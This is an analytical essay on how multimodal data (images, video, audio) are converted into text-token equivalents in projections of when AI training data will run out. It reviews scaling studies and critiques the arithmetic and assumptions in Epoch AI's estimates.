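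The fifty billion tokens also have little effect on the loss. With a β of 0.34, losing 5% of the effective data increases the data penalty by 1.7%. In the largest run, which had 12.6 billion parameters, the text loss was 2.43, only 0.52 above the irreducible loss. Even if all of that 0.52 were data penalty, a 1.7% increase would raise the loss by 0.4%, which is less than the formula's 2.5% error in predicting the text loss for that run.

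A direct comparison in the paper's appendix also suggests a small effect. Khandelwal and colleagues kept 100 billion text tokens in every run and changed the rest of the mixture from 45 billion image and 5 billion audio tokens to 25 billion of each. The text loss stayed flat. The coefficients imply that the second mixture has almost 10% more effective text data, but that would reduce the data penalty by only about 3%, which is easy to miss in a plot.

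The effect of audio on text is even less certain. When Khandelwal and colleagues left out one model size at a time, the coefficient's standard deviation was 0.37, more than twice the original estimate of 0.15. They conclude that audio makes no significant difference to text. On this evidence, an audio token is worth about zero text tokens, with a wide margin of error in both directions.

In the other direction, whether text can stand in for images depends on the task. Khandelwal and colleagues repeated the fit separately for predicting captions from images and predicting images from captions. The coefficient for text was +0.40 for the first task and −0.72 for the second, so text helps a model understand images but hinders it in generating them. This makes sense because captions consist of words, while most image tokens record visual detail that text rarely describes.

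### What the formula rules out

Khandelwal and colleagues also considered a simpler formula for effective data:

effective text data = text tokens + τ × image tokens

Here τ is the conversion factor that a projection needs. They rejected this version because a negative τ could make the effective data negative when a mixture contains many images and little text. In the formula they chose, images can only multiply the value of the text, so a model trained on no text has no effective text data, no matter how many images it sees. Even a coefficient of +0.5 would increase the effective text data by at most 65%.

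This is an assumption. It seems sensible for large quantities, because nobody expects a model to learn English grammar from photographs without words. But it means we can't tell from the fitted formula whether images could replace text on a large scale, only whether they make the existing text more or less valuable.

An experiment with program code comes closer to a test of replacement. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, replaced part of the English text with Python code, and tested the models on 19 language tasks. The average score did not fall when code replaced up to half of the text, but it fell rapidly when code replaced more. Scores on two of the tasks, one of which tests reasoning, jumped as soon as the training data included some code.

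Up to that limit, one code token appears to be worth about one text token. This assumes that the missing 42 billion text tokens would have improved the scores, which is uncertain because the models did just as well when they saw 42 billion unique text tokens twice. Even so, the experiment measures how much text a developer can remove before the model gets worse at language, which is the quantity needed for a projection. Code is also a favourable case for substitution, because it consists of written symbols, often with English comments, and a text tokenizer can process it.

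### Repeated images and recordings

A developer who runs out of fresh data can train on the same data again. Muennighoff and colleagues studied this for text in over 400 training runs, using models with up to 9 billion parameters. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion unique tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

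They also devised the formula for effective data that Cuervo and Marxer later used for speech. Dividing it by the number of unique tokens gives φ(r), with the same constant R*. Each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. However often the model trains on the data, φ can't exceed 1 + R*, so all the repeats together can add at most as much as R* passes over fresh data.

Muennighoff and colleagues found an R* of about 15 for text, and Khandelwal and colleagues found 1.00 for images and 1.76 for audio. The table shows what these constants imply, using the more exact value of 15.4 for text.

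| Pass over the same data | Text | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the second pass | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Value of the third pass | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Value of the fifth pass | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Total after five passes | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Total after ten passes | 7.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Limit | 16.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

All the repeats of an image dataset combined are therefore worth at most one pass over fresh data, and those of an audio dataset are worth about 1.8 passes. At the ten epochs that Epoch AI assumes in its projection, the same number of unique tokens would be worth almost four times as much for text as for images.

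The constants come from runs in which the models saw 5 billion unique image or audio tokens up to five times. According to the formula, five passes should be worth about 10 billion fresh tokens for images and 13 billion for audio. In the measured losses, however, five passes over the images did at best as well as 15 billion fresh tokens, and five passes over the audio did about as well as 10 billion. Both kinds of data clearly lose value quickly when repeated, but it is less clear that audio tolerates repetition better than images do.

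Repeating images also hurt larger models more. The two smallest did almost equally well with repeated and fresh images, probably because they were too small to make use of the additional fresh data. The constants are averages over six model sizes, so they could be too optimistic for models much larger than 8.3 billion parameters.

### Sparse models and repetition

The contrast with text may be partly due to the type of model. Muennighoff and colleagues trained dense models, while Khandelwal and colleagues trained sparse mixture-of-experts models. Khandelwal and colleagues also never repeated the text, so their study has no text value to compare with the other two.

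Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, compared dense and sparse models trained on repeated text. They kept the total number of training tokens fixed and reduced the number of unique ones, so the text was repeated more often. Dense models with 80 million parameters got slightly worse at eight passes over the unique tokens, while sparse models that used the same number of parameters per token got worse at four. The sparse models were better than the dense ones at 16 passes but worse at 32.

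The effect of repeating training data depended more on a model's total number of parameters than on the number used per token. Repetition affected a dense model with 200 million parameters about as strongly as it affected sparse models with a similar total that used only 80 million per token. A larger total gives a model more capacity to memorise its training data.

Jha and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. The router, which assigns tokens to experts, settles early. After a tenth of the training, it sent 60% of tokens to the same main expert as at the previous check, and by the end it sent over 95%. Each expert therefore sees the same small part of the data repeatedly. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, greatly reduced the damage without making the router less settled, so the damage probably comes more from the specialised experts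 than from the router itself. With strong dropout, sparse models did better than dense ones even after 64 passes through the data, though still worse than with fresh data.

Sparsity is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The sparse models in this experiment tolerated two passes over text well, whereas in the study by Khandelwal and colleagues a second pass over images was worth only 63% as much as a pass over new ones. But results also differ widely between studies of the same kind of data. Cuervo and Marxer's R* for speech was 25, compared with 1.76 for audio here. They used dense models and tokens that record mainly what the speaker said, while WavTokenizer's tokens also record the voice and background. A model can memorise these details, but they don't help it predict other recordings.

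R* depends on how a model learns as well as on the data. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the same repetition formula to compare models that predict one token after another with diffusion models, which restore a corrupted sequence. It finds that diffusion models do better when data are scarce. A projection therefore has little basis for applying the R* value for text to images or audio.

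### Real images and blank ones

*More Than Seeing*, by researchers at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, separates the effect of images from that of the text around them. The researchers trained pairs of models on 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. One model in each pair received the real images, while the other received the same text in the same order with blank padding in place of every image patch. They trained pairs at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion parameters per token, and calculated the loss only on text.

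The two models in a pair performed almost equally well on plain text. The loss with blank images differed from the loss with real ones by between −0.095% and +0.128%, with an average close to zero. The best split of compute between parameters and data hardly changed, and average scores on 15 language benchmarks were similar.

Loss on the text accompanying the images was 3.4% higher with blank images than with real ones at the smallest compute budget, and 8.1% higher at the largest. The gap grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.256, so ten times the compute increased it by a factor of about 1.8. Larger models evidently make better use of images when predicting the accompanying text.

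In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, an earlier paper from the group behind *More Than Seeing*, image-and-text data replaced some of the compute needed for plain text. *More Than Seeing* uses the same quantities of data, and its models predict plain text equally well with blank images. The earlier saving therefore probably came from the text in the image-and-text data, not from the images. A projection that counts the image patches as additional text tokens would then attribute the text's contribution to the images.

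The researchers also tested whether training with images helps with spatial problems described only in words, such as following a route or planning how to stack blocks. The largest model averaged 44.3% after training with real images and 39.9% after training with blank ones. During its training, the advantage from real images was most consistent in tracking where objects are (2.9 percentage points on average), navigation (3.0) and planning (5.2). The average difference was below 0.6 points in geometry, physical common sense and the relative positions of objects.

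In the planning test, each model had to write out every move needed to build a tower of blocks, and one illegal move made the answer wrong. The model trained with real images solved 27.6% of the problems and the other solved 21.0%. For towers of 5 to 12 blocks, the scores were 16.6% and 13.0%. The model trained with real images was less likely to stop before the tower was complete, but it broke the rules about twice as often, usually by trying to pick up a block with another on top.

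These gains are less certain than the results on loss, because the researchers trained each model only once and the overall advantage varied irregularly with size. It was 3.6 points for the 128-million-parameter model, about 1.2 for two larger ones, and 4.4 for the largest. Some of this variation could be chance.

### Why the two 2026 studies differ

Khandelwal and colleagues found that images interfere with learning text, but *More Than Seeing* found no such effect. The results most likely differ because Khandelwal and colleagues' models had to predict every image token, including detail such as the exact texture of a lawn. Predicting all those tokens takes up parameters and influences every training step. The models in *More Than Seeing* only read the images, so training rewarded them only for using whatever in the picture helped to predict words.

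The finding that text and images worked well together when the model predicted captions, but conflicted when it predicted images, supports this explanation. But predicting images can't be the only source of harm, since Tong and colleagues' models also generated images, yet did slightly better on text after training on video without captions.

The studies also compare different things. Khandelwal and colleagues changed the amounts of text and images in the mixture, whereas in *More Than Seeing* both models in a pair processed the same number of tokens and the same captions. If captions harm the prediction of ordinary web text, or if image positions take up capacity even when blank, the harm would be equal in both models and the comparison wouldn't show it. So both results can be true. Image content may do nothing for predicting plain text, while having to generate images makes it slightly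 worse.

Both studies used far less training data than current commercial models. The largest run in the first used 200 billion tokens and the largest in the second 325 billion, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. A developer training at that scale has much less fresh text left to add, so images might be worth more than they were in these experiments. Aghajanyan and colleagues predict that competition between modalities fades as models grow, though their only large test was on speech and text.

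Khandelwal and colleagues warn that their coefficients probably depend on the tokenizers and the quality of the data. The coefficient for images uses the share of tokens in the mixture, which changes with the tokenizer. If a coarser tokenizer turned the same photographs into a quarter as many tokens, the 100 billion image tokens in their example would become 25 billion. With the same coefficient, these would cancel only about 14 billion text tokens instead of 50 billion. In practice the coefficient would also change, but nobody has measured by how much.

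The choice of loss as the measure matters at least as much. In *More Than Seeing*, the content of the images is worth about zero when measured by loss on plain text, but far more when measured by the spatial tests. As training went from 25 billion to 325 billion tokens, the largest model with blank images improved from 20.8% to 39.9% on those tests, or about 5 points per doubling of the data. At that rate, it would need about 80% more data, or 260 billion more tokens, to match the model that saw real images. By this rough calculation from a single pair of models, the images in 75 billion tokens of image-and-text data are worth about 260 billion tokens of the blank-image mixture, or more than three for each token of image-and-text data.

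## How projections of data exhaustion convert images, video and audio

The best-known projections of when training data will run out come from Epoch AI, which has changed its treatment of images, video and audio with each publication. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues counted the number of images without converting them to tokens. Their 2024 revision counted each image as 30 text tokens, while a separate Epoch AI study from August 2024 used 22. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* gave no conversion factor. The table shows what each publication assumes.

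| Publication | One image | One second of video | One second of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2022 | One image | One image | Speech counted in words |
| Revision, 2024 | 30 tokens | 30 tokens in the explanation, 10 in the arithmetic | No separate estimate |
| Study of August 2024 | 22 tokens (range 2 to 290) | 22 tokens (range 2 to 290) | Just under 100 tokens |
| *AI in 2030*, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

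The estimates of 30 and 22 are close, but that is weak evidence that either is right. Both use the same low figure for the information in an image, and Jaime Sevilla, who led the August study, also co-wrote the other paper.

### Images counted as images

Villalobos and colleagues needed no conversion factor in their 2022 paper because they counted words and images separately and compared each stock only with training sets of the same kind. The largest image dataset at the time had 3 billion images, while they estimated that the internet held 8.1 to 23 trillion.

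They used two methods to project when image datasets would exhaust this stock. If the datasets kept growing at 18% to 31% a year, as they had in the past, exhaustion would come around 2046, with a 90% interval from 2037 to 2063. If they grew as fast as the supply of compute allowed, it would come around 2039, with an interval from 2032 to 2050. The second projection was less certain for images than for text, partly because images have different resolutions and therefore different numbers of tokens.

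The image stock includes video, with each second of usable YouTube video counted as one image. Video that shows only a still background, for example, is excluded. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10% to 50% of uploaded hours are usable, which adds 120 to 620 billion images a year. Photographs on social media add another 170 billion to 1 trillion, after a correction for people sharing the same picture several times. At the midpoints of these ranges, video makes up about 40% of the yearly total.

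The paper says these video figures assume 500 hours of uploads per minute, but that rate would give only 95 to 473 billion images. The published range fits a rate of 650 hours per minute, halfway between 500 and the 800 that a footnote mentions as possible.

The estimate of text also includes speech from the same videos. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 5% to 50% of the uploaded hours contain speech, at 9,000 words per hour. One second of a filmed lecture could therefore count as an image in one stock and as 2.5 words in the other. This is double counting only if the stocks are added together.

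The lower bound on the stock of images is doubtful. The paper's best estimate is 4.4 trillion images, which lies outside its 90% interval of 8.1 to 23 trillion. The interval combines two models, with ranges of 5 to 18 trillion and 0.65 to 2.6 trillion, so the lower bound should probably be 0.81 trillion. It would then be 270 times the size of the largest dataset, instead of 2,700 times.

Separate estimates of the text and image stocks can't show whether images would help a language model that has run out of text, a limitation Villalobos and colleagues acknowledged. If training on several kinds of data turned out to work better than training on one, the stocks would effectively merge. Adding them together requires a common unit, and the revised paper uses the text token.

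### Thirty tokens per image

The 2024 revision concentrates on text and covers other data in an appendix. Villalobos and colleagues wanted to check whether leaving out images and video would change their conclusions, so a rough factor was enough for this purpose. They took the geometric mean of a low value and a high value:

√(3 × 300) = 30 tokens per image

The low value comes from Henighan and colleagues' estimate that an image is worth 2 to 3 words. The high value is based on image encoders, which often use hundreds of tokens per image, probably with a lot of redundancy. The paper doesn't give an exact high value, but 300 fits the result. Using the 196 patches of a standard Vision Transformer as the high value would give 24 tokens, and using the 576 patches of LLaVA-1.5 would give 42.

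The low value is the overlap between a tiny picture and its caption, and the high value is the length of the sequence that a model has to process. Their geometric mean, a factor of ten from each, measures neither information nor computation. It would be a sensible compromise if both values estimated the same quantity and nobody knew which was closer to the truth.

The low value is also more likely to change than the high one, because it comes from 32-by-32-pixel images with ordinary web captions. If a normal photograph and a thorough description of it shared as much information as 100 text tokens, the same method would give √(100 × 300), or about 173 tokens per image.

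Villalobos and colleagues give a total of 300 trillion tokens for images. At 30 tokens each, that is 10 trillion images, or 1 trillion a year for ten years. In the appendix text, they mention a couple of trillion pictures a year, which would double the total. In a footnote, they mention about 100 pictures per person, or only 0.8 trillion a year for 8 billion people.

All of these figures count pictures that people take, many of which never leave the owner's phone. The 2022 paper's best estimate of the number of images on the internet was less than half as many. The revision therefore compares public text with a partly private stock of images.

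### The total for video

The revision counts each second of video as an independent image. The rest of the calculation has four steps:

1. People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 0.95 trillion seconds a year.
2. Ten years at this rate give 9.5 trillion seconds.
3. At 30 tokens per second, these are worth about 284 trillion text tokens.
4. YouTube has 7% of internet traffic. If it also has 7% of all video, the total is 284 trillion divided by 0.07, or about 4,050 trillion tokens.

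Villalobos and colleagues report 100 trillion for the third step and 1,350 trillion for the total. Both figures fit a factor of 10 tokens per second, which gives 95 trillion and 1,350 trillion. They probably changed the factor and didn't update the calculation. The paper gives no argument for 10 tokens per second, and the explanation it does give leads to a total three times as large as the reported one.

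This affects their conclusion that including video wouldn't change their results significantly. Their reason is that the stock of video is similar to the stock of text on the web. The indexed web, the part that search engines cover, has about 500 trillion tokens of text. The printed total for video is 2.7 times that, which could still count as similar in such a rough estimate, but the corrected total is eight times the text total.

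In a footnote, Villalobos and colleagues give a reason to prefer a lower factor. People speak at 100 to 160 words per minute, so if the useful information in videos is mostly in the spoken words, a second of video can't be worth more than 4 to 5 tokens. They therefore describe 30 as an upper bound. This doesn't fit well with the main text, where 30 is a middle value for images and a second of video is as valuable as an image. The argument also doesn't apply to footage without speech, such as a recording of someone repairing a bicycle.

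Dividing by 7% affects the estimate more than choosing between 10 and 30 tokens. It implies that other sites together have 13 times as much video as YouTube, but traffic includes visits to search engines, shops and news sites, many of which have little video. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that shares of traffic and content may differ, and add that it is hard to argue that other platforms have more varied and useful videos. If they are right about this, the useful stock is closer to 10 trillion seconds than to the 135 trillion in their calculation.

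They also point out that people could easily produce far more video. Manufacturers made 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded continuously, they would produce over 1,000 times the existing stock of video in a year. A factor of 30 tokens per second could hardly apply to this footage, because most of it would show the inside of a pocket or an empty room. The average number of tokens per second therefore depends on who is filming and why.

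The revision also converts astronomy and genetics data to tokens, but without correcting for redundancy. These fields produce several million terabytes of compressed data a year, which Villalobos and colleagues equate with about 10^18 tokens. That would be roughly a thousand times their estimates for text, images and video. They do not use this figure because the data are extremely redundant and noisy, and because nobody knows how much such data would help a model with text. The same objections apply less strongly to images and video, where the paper relies on the factor of 30 to account for them.

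### A range from 2 to 290 tokens

The August 2024 study examines whether the compute used to train AI models can keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. A shortage of data is one of four possible limits it covers, along with electric power, chip production and unavoidable delays in computation. The main estimate includes images, video and audio, so the conversion factor matters more than it did in an appendix.

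Epoch AI starts from the idea that future tokenizers will use a number of tokens roughly proportional to the information in an image. It then collects figures from existing work:

| Source of the figure | Image size | Calculation | Text tokens per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues | 32 × 32 | 2 to 3 words | 2 to 4 |
| TiTok | 256 × 256 | 32 × 11/16 | 22 |
| OpenAI's charge for GPT-4o | 512 × 512 | None | 255 |
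| A tokenizer from 2023 with 262,144 codebook entries | 256 × 256 | 256 × 18/16 | About 290 |
| Chameleon | 512 × 512 | None | 1,024 |

The study calls Chameleon, in the last row, the most straightforward application, but leaves it out of the range of 2 to 290 on the grounds that the other evidence points to lower values. It also doesn't adjust Chameleon's figure for codebook size, although it adjusts the figures for the other two discrete tokenizers. With Chameleon's codebook of 8,192 entries, the adjusted figure would be 1,024 × 13/16 = 832, almost three times the upper end of the range.

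The rows are hard to compare because, like the two ends of the earlier geometric mean, they measure different things. The first is an overlap with a caption, the third is a billing rule, and the other three are numbers of tokens from which a decoder can rebuild a picture. The images also differ in size by a factor of up to 256, and the study doesn't correct for this. Per pixel, Henighan and colleagues' figure is about nine times as high as TiTok's, even though it serves as the lower bound.

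The central guess of 22 tokens comes from TiTok alone. It looks like a cautious middle value because it happens to be close to 24, the geometric mean of 2 and 290. Epoch AI justifies choosing a low number by arguing that Chameleon's 1,024 tokens will fall as tokenizers become more efficient.

More efficient tokenizers reduce the computation that an image requires, but they don't reduce what a model could learn from it. If a new tokenizer needed only 16 tokens where TiTok needs 32, then by the study's method every existing photograph would count as half as much training data. The projected shortage would come sooner, even though all the photographs would still be available.

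### The adjustment for codebook size

TiTok's 32 tokens become 22 because each of them can carry fewer bits than a text token. Epoch AI assumes a text vocabulary of 65,536 entries, or 2^16, which gives each token a capacity of 16 bits. It assumes a TiTok codebook of 2,048 entries, or 2^11, with a capacity of 11 bits per token. The conversion is then

32 tokens × 11 bits / 16 bits = 22 text tokens

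In a note, the study describes TiTok's codebook as "70% smaller" than a typical text vocabulary. With 2,048 entries against 65,536, it is 97% smaller. The 70% seems to come from comparing the bits each token can carry, since a TiTok token's 11 bits are 69% of a text token's 16.

The codebook size also doesn't match the TiTok paper, whose final version uses 4,096 entries. At 12 bits per token, the result is 24 text tokens. Using Llama 3's larger vocabulary for the text side brings it back down to 23. These corrections are small because the method depends on the logarithm of the codebook size.

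A more serious problem is that the adjustment compares capacities, and capacity is only an upper limit on information. If a developer doubled the text vocabulary by adding entries that never occur, the capacity of a text token would rise from 16 to 17 bits. Every image would then count as 21 text tokens instead of 22, although neither the text nor the images had changed.

One could instead compare how much information the tokens actually carry. By Shannon's estimates, a token of ordinary English has an entropy of about 2.5 to 5.4 bits. TiTok's 32 tokens for an image carry at most 384 bits, equivalent to 71 to 154 such text tokens, and may well carry less. In Henighan and colleagues' experiments, the coarse tokenizer's tokens had an entropy of about half their capacity. If the same is true of TiTok, the image is equivalent to 35 to 76 text tokens.

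So 22 is probably too low as a comparison of bits, but not necessarily as a measure of learning, because many of an image's bits describe details that are useless for predicting text. In the experiments with real and blank images, the content of the pictures made almost no difference to the prediction of plain text. Correcting the entropy would raise the factor, but the training evidence is a reason to lower it if the goal is to replace text. The study's method can't determine how large either correction should be.

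TiTok's tokens are also enough to rebuild a picture only because the decoder has already learned from many similar ones. For the first photographs of something new, such as an unfamiliar species or a newly released machine, 22 tokens would leave out most of what a model has to learn.

### A second of video

For video, Epoch AI starts with speech and assumes 2 to 10 words per second, or 2 to 13 tokens, which it says reflect typical speaking speeds. The upper end is far too high, since 10 words per second is 600 words per minute, almost four times the fastest rate that Villalobos and colleagues mention. The lower end of 2 tokens per second is slightly below the 3 to 4 in transcripts of English speech. Epoch AI uses this lower end as its lower bound for video, and its upper bound is 290 tokens, the same as for an image.

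The study also compares file sizes, putting a high-resolution photograph at about 2 megabytes and an hour of high-definition video at about 1 gigabyte. That is about 0.28 megabytes per second of video, which the study gives as 0.2. It concludes that a second of video contains less information than ten images. Its figures support a much stronger conclusion, that a second of video contains only about a seventh as much information as one image.

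Epoch AI's central guess counts both an image and a second of video as 22 tokens. If it kept the image at 22 and scaled by file size, a second of video would count as about 3 tokens, close to the rate for a transcript. Epoch AI presents the file-size comparison as evidence that video is redundant, but its central guess doesn't adjust for this.

File sizes are a poor guide. A 2-megabyte photograph usually has many more pixels than a frame of high-definition video, and a video codec can discard more detail because viewers don't notice the loss in a moving picture. TiTok's figure is for images of 256 by 256 pixels, which take up much less than 2 megabytes.

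The amount of video changed much more between the two 2024 estimates than the conversion factor did. The August study multiplies about 14 billion YouTube videos by an average length of 615 seconds to get 8.6 trillion seconds, close to the 9.5 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues calculated from upload rates. Epoch AI then argues that the whole internet probably doesn't have much more video than this, since YouTube already has 7% of all traffic, and rounds the total to 10 trillion seconds.

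Villalobos and colleagues used the same 7% to conclude that there was 14 times as much video on the internet as on YouTube. Neither inference is strong, because a site's share of traffic doesn't measure how much video it has. With the smaller stock and Epoch AI's 22 tokens per second, video comes to 220 trillion tokens, about a sixth of the 1,350 trillion printed in the other paper. The smaller number of seconds accounts for the whole drop, since Epoch AI's factor is more than twice the 10 tokens per second used in the earlier arithmetic.

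### A second of audio

Epoch AI converts audio to text tokens using a bit rate. Neural codecs can store sound at less than 1,500 bits per second with quality comparable to ordinary codecs at much higher rates. Dividing 1,500 by 16 bits per text token gives about 94, which the study rounds to "<100" text tokens per second.

The audio figure of 94 tokens per second is more than four times the central guess of 22 for video. By these factors, a podcast would have fewer tokens if it were filmed, even though the filmed version contains at least as much information as its soundtrack.

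The contradiction arises because the study applies different standards to sound and pictures. For images, it uses the smallest number of tokens from which a tokenizer can make a convincing picture, even if the details differ from the original. For audio, it uses the bit rate of a codec that people listen to. Treating video like audio would mean dividing a video file's bit rate by 16, which gives about 139,000 text tokens per second at the study's figure of 1 gigabyte per hour.

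One can also apply the image standard to audio. WavTokenizer's low setting reconstructs natural-sounding speech from 40 tokens per second of 12 bits each, which are worth 30 text tokens per second after the codebook adjustment. AudioLM's semantic tokens, which preserve most of the words but not the voice, use 250 bits per second, or about 16 text tokens per second. By this standard, audio and video have similar conversion factors.

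For speech, a note in the same study on transcribing podcasts assumes only 3 text tokens per second, compared with almost 100 when the same conversation is counted as audio. (The note also miscalculates its total. It gives 2.7 billion tokens, but 30 million podcasts of 10 minutes each at 3 tokens per second come to 54 billion.) Audio does contain more than the words, including the speaker's voice and the room's echo. Whether that extra information justifies counting about 30 times as many tokens depends on whether the model is meant to generate speech or text.

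The high factor has little effect on the total because the study counts so little audio. It estimates 0.5 to 1 trillion seconds of publicly available recordings, including about 350 billion seconds of podcasts and about 24 billion seconds of songs on Spotify. At 100 tokens per second, this comes to 50 to 100 trillion tokens. The study leaves out video soundtracks, because they overlap with the pictures, and recordings that people have already transcribed, such as audiobooks.

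The conversion factor would matter more if developers could use private recordings. Epoch AI estimates that WhatsApp voice messages alone amount to 1 to 10 trillion seconds over ten years. At 100 tokens per second, they would equal 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, up to twice the text on the indexed web. At the transcript rate of 3 tokens per second, they would equal at most 30 trillion.

### Whether other data would triple the stock

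According to Epoch AI, images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training. The study's own central values add up to less:

| Kind of data | Amount | Tokens each | Text-token equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | | | About 500 trillion |
| Images | 10 trillion | 22 | 220 trillion |
| Video | 10 trillion seconds | 22 | 220 trillion |
| Audio | 0.5 to 1 trillion seconds | 100 | 50 to 100 trillion |
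| Total | | | 990 to 1,040 trillion |

The total is about twice the amount of text. The claim that the data would triple probably comes from a remark that image and video content "might each contribute as much as text", which would triple the stock. Under the Chinchilla rule, three times the data goes with nine times the compute, and the study says that training runs could be ten times larger than with text alone. But 220 trillion is less than half of 500 trillion, and twice the data would allow runs about four times as large.

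For the data to triple with the same stocks, each image and each second of video would have to be worth 45 to 48 tokens. That is well inside the range of 2 to 290, so tripling is possible on the study's assumptions, though it doesn't follow from the central guess.

The study's main result comes from a simulation instead of this sum. Epoch AI chose a low, a middle and a high guess for each uncertain quantity and fitted a distribution to them. The simulation draws a random value for each quantity, calculates the available data, and repeats this many times. The stocks of text, images and video are correlated, so a draw with a lot of text usually has a lot of images too. This makes very low and very high totals more common.

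The simulation gives an 80% interval of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, though another passage in the study gives 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion. A distribution that stretches much further upward than downward can have an average well above its central value, so the simulation could be another source of the tripling. The study doesn't explain the connection.

To show how the upper end could arise, Epoch AI works through an example:

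1. The indexed web has 2 quadrillion tokens of text.
2. There are 40 trillion images and seconds of video, worth 100 tokens each, which adds 4 quadrillion.
3. The total of 6 quadrillion doubles by 2030.
4. Developers discard 80% of it because of low quality, which leaves 2.4 quadrillion.
5. They train on the rest for ten epochs, which gives 24 quadrillion, or roughly the 20 quadrillion in the study.

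Two thirds of this total is visual, so the upper end depends more on images and video than on text. The last two steps apply experience with text to all the data. The 80% comes from filtering web pages, whereas NVIDIA kept at most 8% of its raw video for the main training of its Cosmos models. Ten epochs count as ten times the data, although Khandelwal and colleagues found that all repeats of an image dataset together were worth at most one additional pass.

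In its central estimate, Epoch AI assumes that filtering for quality reduces the text to a fifth and that developers train on what remains for five epochs, so the two adjustments cancel out. They wouldn't cancel out for images if repeating images is worth much less than repeating text.

Epoch AI calls the conversion range of 2 to 290 tokens "an extremely rough guess" with considerable room for disagreement. It also warns that there is little research on whether learning from one kind of data helps with another, and that images and video may do little to improve reasoning. Of the four limits it examines, data has the widest range of uncertainty.

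To expand the stock substantially, developers would also have to train on far more non-text data than text. According to the study, images make up 10% to 40% of the training data of current multimodal models, which is enough to teach a model to understand and generate pictures. Developers might go beyond this share because good audiovisual models are valuable in themselves, for example as voice assistants or as programs that operate a web browser. In that case, the additional data would support further training without replacing any text.

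### Estimates since 2024

Epoch AI returns to the question, less precisely, in *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It writes that it is unclear how to measure the equivalence of images, video and audio to text, but suggests that such data could increase the public stock tenfold or more, on assumptions "based on existing tokenisation schemes". The report doesn't name the schemes or show the calculation.

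The tenfold figure fits at least two sets of earlier assumptions. A tenfold increase from 500 trillion text tokens requires another 4,500 trillion. If the internet has 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, as in the August 2024 study, each image or second would have to be worth 225 tokens. This is ten times the earlier central guess, but close to the 258 tokens per frame that older Gemini models used. If there are 135 trillion seconds of video, as Villalobos and colleagues calculated, about 31 tokens are enough, which is almost exactly the factor in their explanation. It is unclear whether Epoch AI has raised its factor or returned to the larger stock of video.

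The report also adds a condition that the earlier calculations lacked, which is that more multimodal data would keep training on its current path only if it improved useful abilities enough. In 2025, Epoch AI considered models worse at answering questions about images than at text, because they still performed below humans on simpler questions. It therefore expected developers to use much more of this data in the near term, but was unsure whether they would continue. Developers can test this condition by training models, which makes it more useful than another estimate of tokens per image.

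Publications outside Epoch AI have relied on its figures without adding a conversion factor of their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats Epoch AI's projection that the data could run out between 2026 and 2032. That projection covers only text, so it does not depend on whether an image is counted as 30 or 22 tokens. The report also finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data, which AI models generate, can fully replace real data in the main phase of training.

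Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) does not convert between types of data. It shows Epoch AI's records of training sets and explains that there is "no universal unit for measuring size". The records count tokens for text models, pictures for image models and clips for video models, much like the 2022 projection. This works for tracking each field separately, but there is no obvious unit for a model trained on all three.

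Epoch AI's more recent work is about other limits, and the 2026 entries on its *AI scaling* page deal mainly with chips, data centres and spending on compute. Training reports are also becoming less helpful. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their most compute-intensive models, so outsiders can't compare the projected factors with the amounts of image, video and audio data these developers use.

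## How much the conversion factor changes the projected stock

Epoch AI's study of August 2024 puts the stock at about 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web, 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If these amounts stay fixed and one factor applies to both an image and a second of video, the total is

total = 500 trillion + 20 trillion × tokens per image or second

The totals, compute figures and delays below come from simple arithmetic on these stocks; Epoch AI did not publish them. They exclude audio, which would add at most 100 trillion tokens.

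### From 2 to 1,024 tokens

The table uses the two ends of Epoch AI's range, its central guess of 22, and the 1,024 tokens that Chameleon uses for an image. Compute follows from the Chinchilla rule, C ≈ 0.3 × D². The last column shows how long the additional data would last if training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the rate that Villalobos and colleagues found for about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024.

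| Tokens per image or second | Images and video (trillion tokens) | Total with text (trillion tokens) | Compute (operations) | Compute compared with text alone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0 | 500 | 7.5 × 10^28 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 40 | 540 | 8.7 × 10^28 | 1.2 times | 1 month |
| 22 | 440 | 940 | 2.7 × 10^29 | 3.5 times | 9 months |
| 290 | 5,800 | 6,300 | 1.2 × 10^31 | 159 times | 2.9 years |
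| 1,024 | 20,480 | 20,980 | 1.3 × 10^32 | 1,760 times | 4.3 years |

Raising the conversion factor from 2 to 290 tokens increases the total almost twelvefold and the compute about 136-fold. The date moves by less than three years, because a training set that grows 2.4-fold a year soon exhausts even a very large stock. The growth rate is uncertain, and at the ends of Villalobos and colleagues' 95% interval for it, the delay for 290 tokens would be 2.3 or 4.1 years. The delay could be longer if compute grows more slowly after 2030, as they expect.

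The conversion factor has little effect on the projected stock as long as text makes up most of it. Images and video overtake text at 25 tokens each, just above Epoch AI's central guess. Doubling the factor from 2 to 4 tokens adds 7% to the total, while doubling it from 290 to 580 adds 92%.

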